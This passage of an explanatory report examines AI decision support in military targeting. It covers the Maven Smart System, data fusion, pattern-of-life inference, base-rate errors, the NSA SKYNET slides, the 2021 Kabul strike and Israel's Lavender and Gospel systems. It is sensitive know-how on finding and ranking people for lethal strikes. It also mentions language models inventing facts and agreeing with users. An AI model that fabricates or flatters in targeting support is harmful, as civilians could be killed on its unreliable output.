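# AI Support for Military Decisions: Pattern-of-Life Analysis, Target Recommendations and Prediction of Adversary Actions

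## What military decision support systems are and where they enter a decision

A military decision support system is software that gathers, analyses or ranks information, or proposes options, for a human who then decides. Armed forces have had such software for decades, but recent versions use machine learning, and lately large language models, to combine more satellite images, drone video, intercepted communications and written reports than any staff could review. Supply officers and wargamers use these systems too, but the use that causes most concern is targeting, which means choosing people and objects to attack and then attacking them. The United States relied on one such platform, the Maven Smart System, in its 2026 air war against Iran, and Israel has reportedly used several in Gaza.

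### One strike through the targeting cycle

*AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (OODA Loop, 2024) describes an exercise on a summer evening in 2020. An AI program instructed to find and suggest targets scanned satellite images and picked out a decommissioned tank. Soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, studying the same images at Fort Liberty, North Carolina, confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a HIMARS, a wheeled rocket launcher. The exercise was an early one, but it followed the steps of a real attack. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that the corps launched its first experiment with Maven in August 2020 and that the test did not go especially well.

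Armed forces arrange these steps in a targeting cycle, which national doctrines divide differently. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a comparison from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, condenses several of these doctrines into four phases: setting the goals; identifying targets and choosing the means of attack; carrying out the mission; and assessing the result. In practice, the phases overlap and forces return to earlier ones. Force is used only in the third phase, but the decision to use it can start in any of the first three.

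Humans still do almost all of the goal-setting. A commander decides what the attacks should achieve, and staff turn that into guidance about what to look for. Blanchard and Bruun consider AI support at this level more an aspiration than a reality for now, although wargaming software may influence the goals indirectly.

Target identification has changed more than any other part of the work. Ten years ago, an analyst looking for a tank would have searched the images by eye, then consulted several systems that did not share data, sometimes carrying printouts between terminals. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first headed the Pentagon's Project Maven, has estimated that people spent about 3 per cent of their time analysing data and 97 per cent obtaining it. His estimate appears in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the fullest public description of the platform, from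 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Now a computer-vision model trained on labelled pictures to recognise tanks puts a yellow box around the object, and the analyst accepts or rejects the label.

A tank in a yellow box is only a candidate target. Staff still have to filter the candidates down to the lawful ones, rank them and assign each to a unit that can fire. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes this process from interviews with the corps and a visit to one of its exercises. Without Maven, people did all of this by hand, including requesting and granting permission and matching a munition to the object. With Maven, the request goes up the chain of command on screen, and an algorithm ranks the available launchers and aircraft. The operator compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, and picks one.

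The next step is the order to strike. Staff used to read the target's details off one system and type them into another, which was slow and prone to error. Once a human has approved, Maven sends the details directly to the Army's artillery control software. In a later exercise, the corps sent detections from its headquarters to an artillery brigade at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, which fired live rounds. It also sent detections through an air operations centre to a B-52, which dropped live bombs at Fort Liberty. The US Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* reports that the corps could complete its review of sensitive targets, a separate approval step, within two hours. After the strike, analysts examine new images to judge the damage, and Maven stores their assessments.

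Planned air attacks are a harder case than artillery. US doctrine still allows 72 hours between the commander's guidance and the start of the flying day. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco estimate that developing and nominating targets takes about 24 hours, matching them with weapons, aircraft and crews takes 30, and writing the orders takes six, with some overlap. Much of the target planning has been done in spreadsheets and slides that headquarters struggle to keep consistent, and an outdated version can lead to civilian deaths or an attack on friendly troops. They found various Air Force tools for parts of this process, some of which use AI, but none that appears to manage all of it. There is a faster procedure for unexpected targets, but only a few aircraft stand by for it.

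### What separates decision support from an autonomous weapon

Blanchard and Bruun define decision support systems as computerised tools that provide information to assist decision making. Drawing on a 2024 expert consultation by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the Geneva Academy, they write that these tools can describe, predict or recommend, and that one system may do any or all of these. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once activated. It need not contain AI, and some experts count landmines as autonomous weapons.

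Autonomous weapons and decision support systems differ in what the human decides. The user of an autonomous weapon decides in advance what type of target it may attack, in what area and for how long, and the weapon then selects the particular object it hits. The user of a decision support system decides whether to attack a particular target, such as a specific tank, at a particular moment. If an autonomous weapon misidentifies a civilian as a combatant, it will attack unless something stops it, whereas the same error in a decision support system does harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. States bound by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must review new weapons for lawfulness. This duty clearly covers autonomous weapons, but whether it covers decision support software is unsettled. The ICRC argues for review where the software forms part of a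 weapon platform or influences how forces use their weapons.

In practice, a setting can move the line within a single system. The American Patriot air defence system has a manual mode, in which the system detects and selects a target and the operator decides whether to engage it, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system also engages the target on its own.

It can also move without anyone changing a setting. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) relays an account by the journalist Katrina Manson, who wrote a book on Project Maven, of an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the software at first but came round. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared, with little view of why the software had flagged them. Blanchard and Bruun call a decision support system a de facto autonomous weapon if its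 operator passively approves whatever comes up. One man's experience doesn't show how common the habit is, and he might have accepted quickly because the suggestions were good. But no one can tell from a record of clicks whether a targeter would have caught a bad suggestion. Whether a human formally approved each strike therefore matters less than how long that person had, what they could see besides the recommendation, and whether they could realistically have refused.

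The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, largely determines what the person should be judging at that moment. Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. Precautions in attack are the duties to verify targets, choose means that limit civilian harm, and cancel an attack that proves unlawful. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. States agree that humans remain responsible for these judgements, but not on how far a human may rely on software in making them.

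### Description, recommendation and prediction

A description is an output about how things are, such as that an object is a tank, or that a man sleeps at one address and drives to another every morning. The second example is a pattern of life, which is a record of the regular movements, contacts and habits of a person, group or place, inferred from observation over time. A description can be false because the software mistakes a lorry for a tank or misses a tank that is there. Probasco reports that soldiers working with Maven noticed an algorithm performing worse as the weather shifted, which they could do because they had the images in front of them, and the developers improved it. A pattern of life is harder to check, because the software may record the movements correctly while the reason for them stays unknown.

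Recommendations name or rank possible targets, or propose a course of action, meaning one complete option for carrying out a mission. A recommendation can be wrong even when the facts behind it are all correct, because it also depends on the criteria the software's designers chose. An algorithm that ranks aircraft by time to strike will favour the closest one, whatever bomb it carries, unless the ranking also accounts for the type of bomb. Omissions are a harder problem, because a commander can reject a poor option on the list but has no prompt to consider a good one that the software left out.

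Predictions concern future events, such as where an enemy column will move next. They fail when the enemy does something new, and an enemy who suspects surveillance has good reason to do so. Nobody can check a prediction when it is needed, and acting on it may make it impossible to check later. After a strike on the column, for example, nobody will learn where it would have gone.

Pattern-of-life analysis, target recommendation and prediction overlap. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of software that flags a person as a potential target because data on his pattern of life correlate with those of people already under suspicion. The system starts by describing how the man behaves and ends with a recommendation about him, without anyone observing him do anything hostile in between.

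### How data fusion builds the picture

All of these outputs depend on data fusion, which combines reports from different sensors and sources into one record of a person, object or place. The version of Maven at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024 by Manson's count, and the number has grown since. They include drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents, many in formats designed for a single sensor. The software first translates their data into a common vocabulary, so that a radar return and a line in a report can both be recorded as a "vehicle" with a position, a type and a time.

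The next step is matching, which means deciding whether separate traces come from the same object. Suppose a satellite photographs a vehicle at two o'clock, and ten minutes later an antenna picks up a military radio 400 metres away. The software or an analyst decides whether the two belong together by comparing place, time and type. People are matched by phone number, name, address and face, but names can be spelled in several ways and phones can change hands. Splitting one object into two records inflates the enemy's numbers. Merging two objects into one record is worse for whoever is wrongly included, because reports about different people then seem to confirm each other, and the combined record looks better supported than either original.

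Entries also vary in age. A map can show a vehicle's position from minutes ago beside a years-old note on what a nearby building is used for, as though both described the present. A time stamp shows when somebody recorded a fact, but someone has to check again to find out whether it is still true.

The user then sees the result on a map or a video feed. Maven marks potential targets with yellow boxes, and friendly forces and no-strike zones with blue ones. Blanchard and Bruun point out that such a display deliberately leaves things out to reduce clutter. Someone other than the user therefore decides beforehand how high a model's confidence score must be for a box to appear.

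The newest layer is a language model, which summarises the records and answers questions about them in ordinary English. In Maven it works through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the US government, told Manson that these models can take in thousands of computer-vision detections and find patterns in them over time. They can also help analysts interpret an adversary's intentions and develop courses of action. This output is harder to check than a yellow box, which an analyst can compare with the image under it. To check a paragraph about what the enemy intends, the analyst has to go back through the records the model used. Language models also invent facts and tend to agree with the person asking. GZERO Media reports that the US military knows of both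 faults and does not yet have sufficient fixes.

### The Maven Smart System

Project Maven began in April 2017 with the narrower job of analyzing drone video. American drones over Iraq and Afghanistan had filmed far more than analysts could watch, and some of the footage was never reviewed. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, set up a small team under Cukor to apply machine learning, and it started by teaching software to classify objects in the video. Google supplied early technology but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-analysis company, joined soon afterwards and has been the main industrial partner ever since.

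Beyond object recognition, Cukor pressed for a single digital map of the battlefield with AI built in, a choice that was controversial within the team, as Manson told the Carnegie Endowment. The result was the Maven Smart System, which the 18th Airborne Corps developed from 2020 in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. At least 21 companies took part, with a new round of building and testing every 90 days. The government owns the system, but Palantir kept the rights to the underlying core platform.

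By March 2026, every US combatant command, the headquarters responsible for a region or a function, had Maven. That month, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered in a memo that it become a "program of record", with its own stable line in the budget, by the end of September (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*, 2026). A senior official told a conference that the number of users had doubled from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). An agreement of 1 October opened Maven to the whole Marine Corps, including reserves (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026). The Marines now file their routine situation reports through it. *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (Vincent), which covered the appointment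 in summer 2026, noted that some sources questioned the system's early impact.

The language model inside Maven has been less settled. The system used Anthropic's Claude during the Iran war. In a 2026 contract dispute, Anthropic refused to drop its limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, which obliges the Pentagon's vendors to remove Claude from their military products, and Anthropic went to court. President Trump gave federal agencies six months to move away from Claude, so Maven did not lose it immediately. DefenseScoop later reported that the department was poised to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic by October. Analysts who had learned where Claude tends to err would then have to learn where its replacement does.

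Officials and journalists cite several figures for what Maven achieves, and the figures do not all count the same thing.

| Figure | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 people against more than 2,000 | Staff of a targeting cell in exercises, against the US cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq | Probasco |
| 1,000 an hour | Decisions to choose or dismiss a target; a goal of army leaders | Probasco |
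| 1,000 a day, rising to 5,000 | Targets the system could process before and after it gained language models | GZERO Media |
| More than 1,000 in 24 hours | Targets struck at the start of the Iran war | CSIS |
| More than 2,000 in 96 hours | Targets identified and bombed in the same war | Terrill |
| 13,000 in 38 days | Targets struck in that war as a whole | Harper |

The comparison of 20 people with 2,000 has been repeated most widely, but without its original qualifications. Probasco first wrote that the corps had shown it could match the performance of the 2003 cell, widely regarded as the most efficient in US military history, with roughly 20 people. The corps did so in exercises, with the enemy equipment on American training grounds, while the 2003 cell was fighting a war. Probasco also withheld the details of the system because it was in operational use, so outsiders cannot tell what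 "performance" covered or whether it included mistakes. In a study two years later, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco wrote simply that 20 soldiers "accomplished targeting work" that had once taken 2,000. The saving in labour is probably real and large, since much of the old work consisted of moving data between systems, but the hundredfold figure comes from exercises.

The rise from 1,000 to 5,000 targets a day comes from Manson's reporting and describes capacity. CSIS traces a matching claim, that language models made targeting five times faster, to an unnamed official in her book. The Iran war averaged about 340 targets a day, roughly a fifteenth of what the software could reportedly process, and even the first day reached only about a fifth. Aircraft, munitions and crews therefore limited the pace of the bombing at least as much as analysis did. If candidates arrive faster than they can be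 struck, staff could in principle be more selective and check each one for longer, or they could just work through the list faster. The throughput figures are not enough to tell which happened.

### Other armed forces

Ukraine has adopted its own system, Delta, which gathers intelligence from many sources to support military decisions. Israel's Gospel recommends targets to human operators, and its Lavender system marks individuals as suspected militants. NATO bought a version of Maven in March 2025 for the command that runs its operations. China is experimenting with decision support at the tactical and strategic levels, according to research cited by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco.

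## Pattern-of-life analysis: inferring who someone is from how they behave

Pattern-of-life analysis looks for regularities in a record of where people go, when, and whom they contact. Armed forces use it to find someone they are already looking for, such as a commander who spends most nights at the same address. They also use it to infer, from behaviour alone, that an unidentified person is probably a fighter. This second use is much less reliable, largely because fighters are rare in most populations.

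### Behaviour, identity and status

A complete record of a man's movements can fail to show who he is, and even an army that knows his movements and his identity may have no right to attack him. Identification means establishing whose movements were recorded. Status is the legal question of whether the rule of distinction permits an attack on him. In case of doubt, the law presumes that he is a civilian.

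In February 2026, Israel killed Ahmad Turmus, a 62-year-old Lebanese man who was the liaison between Hezbollah and the residents of Talloosah, a village less than three miles from the Israeli border. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside Israel's AI targeting system* (2026) describes a system that combines data from phones, traffic cameras, Wi-Fi signals, drones, government databases and social media. An AI specialist who used to work with defence firms told the paper that drones had probably filmed Turmus's face, his home and his number plate. His status was disputed. His family said he was a former fighter who had moved into administration and had spent the ceasefire coordinating repair and civil defence crews, while Israel said he was working on "military and financial matters" to rebuild Hezbollah's infrastructure. Tracking could show that he met a repair crew, but not what he was arranging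 with them.

### From tracks to a score

The method starts from a track, which is a series of timestamped positions. The track may come from a phone's connections to masts, or from a drone following a car across a city.

The system then has to assign each track to one entity. A SIM card and a handset each have their own identity number, so a system that logs both can follow a phone through a change of SIM. The specialist told the Los Angeles Times that switching SIM cards would not have hidden Turmus. But the numbers identify the SIM and the handset, and it is a further assumption that a particular man is carrying the phone.

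The UK government's 2023 doctrine on surveillance and reconnaissance favours activity-based intelligence for pattern-of-life analysis. Analysts tag all data with a place and a time and combine them before interpreting any of them, so that they can notice links nobody had thought to look for. One principle is that all data are equally valid, including data that are quite likely to be wrong. This makes sense in a search for leads, since a doubtful report may turn out to matter, but it would be dangerous to give the same report full weight in deciding that someone is a fighter.

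Next comes a baseline, a description of what is normal for this person or for people like him. The simplest anomaly score is the number of standard deviations between an observation and the baseline average:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the observed value, μ the average and σ the standard deviation, which measures the usual spread. Suppose a man gets home at 18:00 on average, with a standard deviation of 20 minutes. If he arrives at 19:30 one evening, z is 4.5, which is very unusual for him. The score doesn't show why he was late, which could be because he met a militant or because he had a puncture.

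Research systems use much richer baselines. *Geospatial Trajectory Generation via Efficient Abduction* (2024) addresses a problem from HAYSTAC, a programme on normal human movement run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Its method represents a city as a network of places, learns rules from people's past journeys, and generates the least abnormal route that fits the known sightings. *BeSTAD* (2025), also funded by IARPA, is about detecting anomalies in such movement data. One benchmark it cites is synthetic, so the people who generated it can know which journeys are anomalous. An army watching a real town doesn't have that information, and even a correct detection shows only that someone did something unusual.

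Finally, analysts or software link people who contact each other or turn up in the same places. A man who phones a suspected fighter every day comes under more suspicion himself, and so may the brother who sleeps in the same house. If the original suspicion was wrong, the same error affects the assessment of everyone linked to the suspect. Viveros Álvarez (2024), in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, warns that a system may classify people as targets because of remote or irrelevant links, such as having attended the same school.

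### Why most flagged people can be civilians

An anomaly score is not a probability. To get from a piece of evidence to the probability that someone is a fighter, an analyst needs Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

P(F | E) = P(E | F) × P(F) / ( P(E | F) × P(F) + P(E | not F) × P(not F) )

P(F) is the base rate, the share of fighters in the population. P(E | F) is the share of fighters who show the evidence E, and P(E | not F) is the share of everyone else who shows it. The result, P(F | E), is the probability that a person who shows the evidence is a fighter.

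In a hypothetical region of 1,000,000 adults, 2,000 are fighters. Software flags 90 per cent of the fighters and 1 per cent of everyone else.

| | Fighters | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,800 | 9,980 | 11,780 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 988,020 | 988,220 |
| All adults | 2,000 | 998,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,800 of the 11,780 flagged people are fighters, a precision of about 15 per cent, because the software wrongly flags one civilian in a hundred and civilians outnumber fighters 499 to one. A commander who hears that the software catches 90 per cent of fighters and clears 99 per cent of civilians could easily assume that a flagged man is almost certainly a fighter, when the man is probably a civilian. The same arithmetic applies to Israel's Lavender system.

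The flag still raises the probability that someone is a fighter from 0.2 per cent to 15 per cent, which is a good reason to look more closely at him but nowhere near enough to justify an attack. Precision depends heavily on where an army uses the software. In a group where one adult in five is a fighter, the same error rates would give a precision of about 96 per cent, so a figure measured in one place may be badly wrong in another.

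The error rates depend partly on the choice of threshold. *Would you mind being watched by machines?* (2025) explains that a pattern-matching program assigns each record a probability and treats the record as positive if that probability is above the threshold. A program that searches for terrorists has to avoid missing them, so it will also flag many innocent people, and somebody must then narrow the list. A list of more than 200,000 suspects would be useless because nearly everyone on it would be innocent.

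Analysts can narrow a list by checking it against another source. If that source had the same error rates as the software but its errors were independent, it would confirm 1,620 of the flagged fighters and wrongly confirm only about 100 of the flagged civilians, raising precision to 94 per cent.

The gain from a second source depends on the two sources making unrelated mistakes. Imagine that the software flags phones that pass a certain crossroads at night, and the second source is a camera at the same crossroads. A baker on his way to the night shift sets off both. If half of the wrongly flagged civilians also set off the camera, 4,990 of them stay on the list and precision is only about 25 per cent. If the camera flags all the same people as the phone data, precision stays at 15 per cent, even though the screen now shows two confirmations. The number of feeds in a system like Maven is therefore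 a poor guide to how well supported its outputs are. Somebody has to check where each report came from, and Katrina Manson told GZERO Media that the speed of the process is eroding the ability to cross-check.

### Signature strikes and the SKYNET slides

The United States acted on inferences from behaviour long before it had Maven. In what officials and critics called signature strikes, its drones attacked unidentified people because their behaviour matched that of militants. The Jordan Times' *Killer algorithms*, an opinion piece about a family killed in Yemen, argues that American forces had few human informants there and relied instead on bulk collection of signals data. The writer infers that a human "almost certainly" fired on software's recommendation, but this is not documented.

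The results of signature strikes are hard to establish, partly because the attackers often did not know whom they were killing. Between June 2004 and February 2015, the United States launched 413 drone strikes in Pakistan, only some of them signature strikes. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism estimates that the 413 strikes killed between 2,438 and 3,942 people, including 416 to 959 civilians.

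The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) gives a rare view of the statistics behind such a search. It is a set of secret US National Security Agency (NSA) slides from June 2012 about finding couriers for al-Qaeda's leaders through mobile phone records. The analysts had the phone identifiers of seven known couriers and wanted to find others that "behave similarly" among about 55 million phones seen in Pakistan. They computed 80 features of each phone's calls and travel, having noticed that the couriers travelled more often than typical Pakistani users. They deliberately did not use records of who had called whom.

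To test a detector, they trained it on six of the seven couriers and checked how well the seventh courier's phone stood out from 100,000 random phones, which they assumed to be innocent. They repeated this for each courier. The simplest detector measured how close a phone was to the average courier. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, did far better. The table gives the share of innocent phones that each detector flagged when its threshold was set to miss half of the couriers, and how many phones that share would be out of 55 million.

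| Detector | False alarm rate | False alarms among 55 million phones |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the average courier | 20% | 11,000,000 |
| Random forest, known couriers | 0.18% | 99,000 |
| Random forest, with extra training phones | 0.008% | 4,400 |

These rates rest on very little data. With seven couriers, missing one more or one fewer changes the miss rate by 14 percentage points, and 0.008 per cent of 100,000 phones is eight phones. The extra training phones came from NSA reports that contained the word "courier", and the analysts kept only phones with "interesting" travel patterns. So the software was trained partly on phones chosen for the behaviour it was supposed to discover.

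Even if the best rate is right, most alarms would be false because couriers are so rare. Suppose there were 100 of them among the 55 million phones. The detector would flag 50 of them along with about 4,400 other people, so only roughly 1 per cent of those flagged would be couriers.

The analysts also ranked all 55 million phones by score. The NSA was already targeting 21 of the top 500, where chance would have produced fewer than one. The analysts took this as a sign that their method was promising, and it is some evidence, but an NSA target is not necessarily a courier. Among phones that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore, the highest score went to one that probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, a reporter for Al Jazeera. The slides label him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, which he has denied. A reporter who covers militants has to travel to meet them, so his phone records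 may well resemble a courier's.

A dispute followed in 2016, when the technology site Ars Technica quoted a data scientist who called the NSA's use of the method "ridiculously optimistic". SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people?* concluded "probably not" and quoted Patrick Ball of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, who considered random forests a good algorithm in themselves. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* reported the figure of 99,000 false positives, but cautioned that the slides were old and that outsiders did not know whether the agency had refined or dropped the method.

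The sceptics are right about the deaths, because the slides contain error rates and a ranked list but nothing that connects a score to a strike. The 99,000 figure is the number of phones that a threshold would flag, whereas the analysts were examining the top few hundred and called their results preliminary. The statistical criticism is still valid, because a high score was a reason to investigate a phone but very weak evidence that its user was a courier.

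### The Kabul strike of August 2021

On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for a US aid group, and nine other people, seven of them children. According to public accounts, human analysts made the inferences that led to the strike, so the case shows how pattern-of-life analysis can fail even when AI is not involved.

A suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and more than 100 civilians at the airport three days earlier. At a U.S. Central Command press briefing (2021), General Kenneth McKenzie said that in the 36 hours before the strike there had been more than 60 pieces of intelligence about further attacks, some of it conflicting. A white Toyota Corolla appeared repeatedly in this intelligence. As many as six drones were watching a compound that the military associated with ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, when Ahmadi's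 white Corolla stopped there. The strike cell followed it for eight hours. McKenzie's account and New York Times reporting carried by the NZ Herald let us compare the team's interpretations with what was probably happening.

| Time | What the drones filmed | How the team read it | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:52 | The car stops at the watched compound and two men collect a bag | Contact with an ISIS-K safe house | Ahmadi picks up a laptop at his boss's home |
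| 11:19 | Men unload bags and jugs at another compound | Fits a report of an ISIS-K leader dropping off supplies | They are at the aid group's office |
| 14:00 to 15:47 | Men load the boot | They are loading explosives | They are loading water canisters |
| 16:51 | The car backs into a courtyard 3 km from the airport and a man approaches | A co-conspirator meets the driver | Ahmadi comes home |

The first interpretation influenced all the later ones. McKenzie said the team had selected the car because of its movement at a known area of interest, which is the step of linking people by shared location. He maintained that the compound was an ISIS-K site and that rockets came from it the next day. However, a senior official told the New York Times that analysts were considering whether the safe house was a neighbouring building. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, told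 reporters that the intelligence itself was probably sound but that the failure was in correlating it with that particular house and car, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

The Corolla was weak evidence because it is considered the most common vehicle on Afghan roads, according to The Intercept's *No Accountability in Military Probe of Kabul Drone Strike* (2021). If one car in ten in Kabul were a white Corolla, seeing one would multiply the odds that it was the attackers' car by ten at most, and in a city full of cars those odds would still be low. The bag seemed to confirm the suspicion because the airport bomber had used a computer bag, but many office workers carry one too. Said attributed the error partly to confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes.

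McKenzie said the strike did not reflect on the military's normal methods, since the team "did not have the luxury of time to develop pattern of life". This is a reasonable point, because the analysts linked a car to a place and judged its movements suspicious without any baseline for the driver. Ahmadi had worked for the aid group for years, and a week or two of footage would probably have shown him making similar trips. McKenzie's claim that the strike was not rushed is harder to accept. According to Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike*, Said concluded that the compressed timeline had made it difficult to do the careful analysis that catches such errors.

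Software could have prevented some of the mistakes. CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike* reported that video from two minutes before the launch shows a child in the compound, and that Said told reporters the team "100% did not pick up on the child". A detector that scans every frame might have raised an alert, although the figures in the video were partly obscured. A map of aid organisations would have labelled the office correctly if somebody had entered its address. Software could also have followed more cars. McKenzie said that limited resources had kept the team from tracking anyone else as closely, and The Intercept quotes Said admitting that they never tracked the Corolla they should have been looking for.

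Software might not have prevented the mistake about the house. If analysts enter a compound as hostile, the software will raise the score of every car that stops there, including the wrong ones. It might well have misread the water canisters too. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024), a critique of military research funding, questions whether software can reliably recognise even ordinary civilian objects such as boxes in war, let alone activities. Better object recognition would still not reveal what is inside a closed container.

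A combined score could also have hidden the conflicts between reports, which the human team knew about. If their screen had shown only a 90 per cent probability that the car was part of an attack, they could not have told how much of that number came from one stop at 08:52. Automation bias might then have made them less willing to question it. Said recommended a "red team" to argue against the prevailing interpretation, and such a team needs to see each piece of evidence and how the pieces depend on each other. It is hard to judge from outside how far this would have helped in Kabul, because much of the intelligence is secret. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the August 29, 2021, Strike in Kabul, Afghanistan* (2022) also remains classified.

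### How long observation can prevent harm

The Kabul strike is also a reason to watch people longer. McKenzie said there would be more time before future strikes in Afghanistan to monitor a target and establish a pattern of life, which also helps planners assess the risk to civilians. If a force watches a house for two weeks, it may learn when the children leave for school or on which days the target drives alone, and it can time an attack accordingly.

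Pattern-of-life analysis is most reliable when the force already knows whom it is looking for. *Integrating Activity Predictions in Knowledge Graphs* (2025) gives the example of a person who has gone to work at about 8:30 and home at 5 by the same route every workday for a year, and will very probably do so on the next workday. This prediction doesn't require inferring that the person is a fighter, so the low base rate of fighters doesn't matter. Khan and Kumar (2026), in *The hyperwar is here*, report that Israeli and US intelligence used prediction in the killing of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February 2026. This is evidence that such methods can help find a famous man, but not that they can identify an unknown fighter.

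Tracking can also make a warning possible. Turmus's relatives told the Los Angeles Times that an Israeli officer phoned him while he was visiting family and asked whether he wanted to die with those around him or alone. Turmus answered "Alone" and hung up. Because the Israelis knew where he was, they could spare his relatives, and they apparently chose to. But a man whose routine puts him at home every night is easiest to hit then, with his family around him.

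### People whom the method misreads

Shared phones are a basic problem. When relatives share a handset, the software combines their movements and contacts into a single record, which may look more unusual than any one person's would. If a man lends his phone to a cousin in an armed group, the software can attribute the cousin's contacts and night journeys to the phone's owner. Matching the phone with video of whoever is carrying it would help, but only for the few people whom a force can watch that closely.

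War also makes a peacetime baseline unreliable. *Geospatial Trajectory Generation via Efficient Abduction* notes that human movement can change significantly after events such as war, and gives this as a reason for studying normal movement. A displaced family may sleep in four places in a week, travel at night to avoid shelling and buy a new SIM card for whichever network still works. Compared with peacetime habits, this behaviour looks like an attempt to evade surveillance. Developers can retrain the model on wartime data, but the new baseline may be out of date after the next evacuation order.

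Bias in the data is harder to notice, because it can look like a genuine pattern. Viveros Álvarez warns that unrepresentative data may lead a system to single out members of an ethnic group, or even to treat all civilian men as combatants. If nearly all the known fighters in the training data are young men from one district, the software will raise the score of any young man from that district and may miss a woman who fights. Similarly, if earlier analysts recorded every man killed in a strike as a fighter, a model trained on their records will reproduce that assumption. Uneven surveillance adds to the bias. Israeli drones watched the residents of Talloosah constantly because the village supported Hezbollah, so its civilians had far more chances to be seen doing something that looked suspicious than people in places that nobody was filming.

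Some civilians do things that fighters also do. In Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional account of an AI-supported attack, algorithms flag a disused community centre because unmarked trucks keep coming and going. The trucks could be delivering weapons or flour. Ambulance crews and aid workers also make irregular trips to dangerous places, and Viveros Álvarez adds that if fighters misuse one ambulance, a system may start to treat all ambulances as legitimate targets. When the movements are alike, more tracking will not distinguish civilians from fighters. Analysts need information about purpose, from an informant, an employer or a delivery record. In Ahmadi's case, knowing whom he worked for would have explained most of his day.

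## How systems recommend targets, and who sets the threshold

A target recommendation names or ranks people, objects or places that could be attacked. News reports often say that a system "selects" or "generates" targets, which can refer to four different acts: listing, scoring, ranking and approving.

### Listing, scoring, ranking and approving

The system gives each candidate a score, usually for how closely it resembles targets the army already knows, and lists every candidate that scores above a threshold. A place on the list may mean only that somebody should look at the file.

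A ranking can put a less certain target above a more certain one if it also accounts for each target's value. Suppose software gives a 90 per cent probability that one object is a small ammunition store and a 60 per cent probability that another is a long-range rocket launcher, and planners value the store at 2 points and the launcher at 5. Multiplying probability by value gives 1.8 for the store and 3.0 for the launcher, so the launcher ranks first even though it is more likely to have been misidentified.

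Humans approve strikes, but the decision may be split among several people. Israel's armed forces, the IDF (2024), describe a procedure in which an analyst identifies a target, an authorised intelligence officer approves the identification, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. The commander weighs the military advantage against the expected civilian harm, but may well rely on the other two for who the target is. If the analyst and the intelligence officer accept the software's identification without checking it, a strike can go ahead without any of the three having judged whether the target is a fighter.

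### Objects and people

Recommending a rocket launcher as a target is simpler than recommending a person. A launcher is a military objective by its nature, and an analyst can compare the software's label with the picture. The software may still be poor at recognising equipment. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, cites reports from 2024 that Maven's algorithms correctly identified a tank about 60 per cent of the time in good weather and 30 per cent in snow. A building is harder, because it usually becomes a military objective only through its use. A picture may not show that use, and the use can change. A picture of an unarmed man at home doesn't show whether he belongs to an armed group, so the software has to infer his membership from his contacts and habits.

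A recommendation to target a person can also lead to a recommendation to target a building. Israel's Lavender system scores people, and its Gospel system suggests objects to target. The Washington Post reported in December 2024 that estimates from Lavender and other algorithms feed into the Gospel. According to an article in the London Review of Books, the Gospel is used to try to locate the homes of people on Lavender's list. An analyst who then opens the file on a house may find that the address is correct and the building is clearly visible, even though the only reason to attack it is a doubtful score for one of its residents.

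### Scoring people whom nobody has identified

A classifier is software that learns from examples to sort cases into categories. To find unknown fighters, developers give it records of people the army already considers fighters and records of the general population. The software finds which features are more common among the known fighters and scores everyone else by how far they share them. Human Rights Watch (2024) calls the Israeli version positive-unlabelled learning, in which the known fighters are the positives and everyone else is unlabelled. Its description relies on a February 2023 presentation by the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, about a tool "for finding new terrorists".

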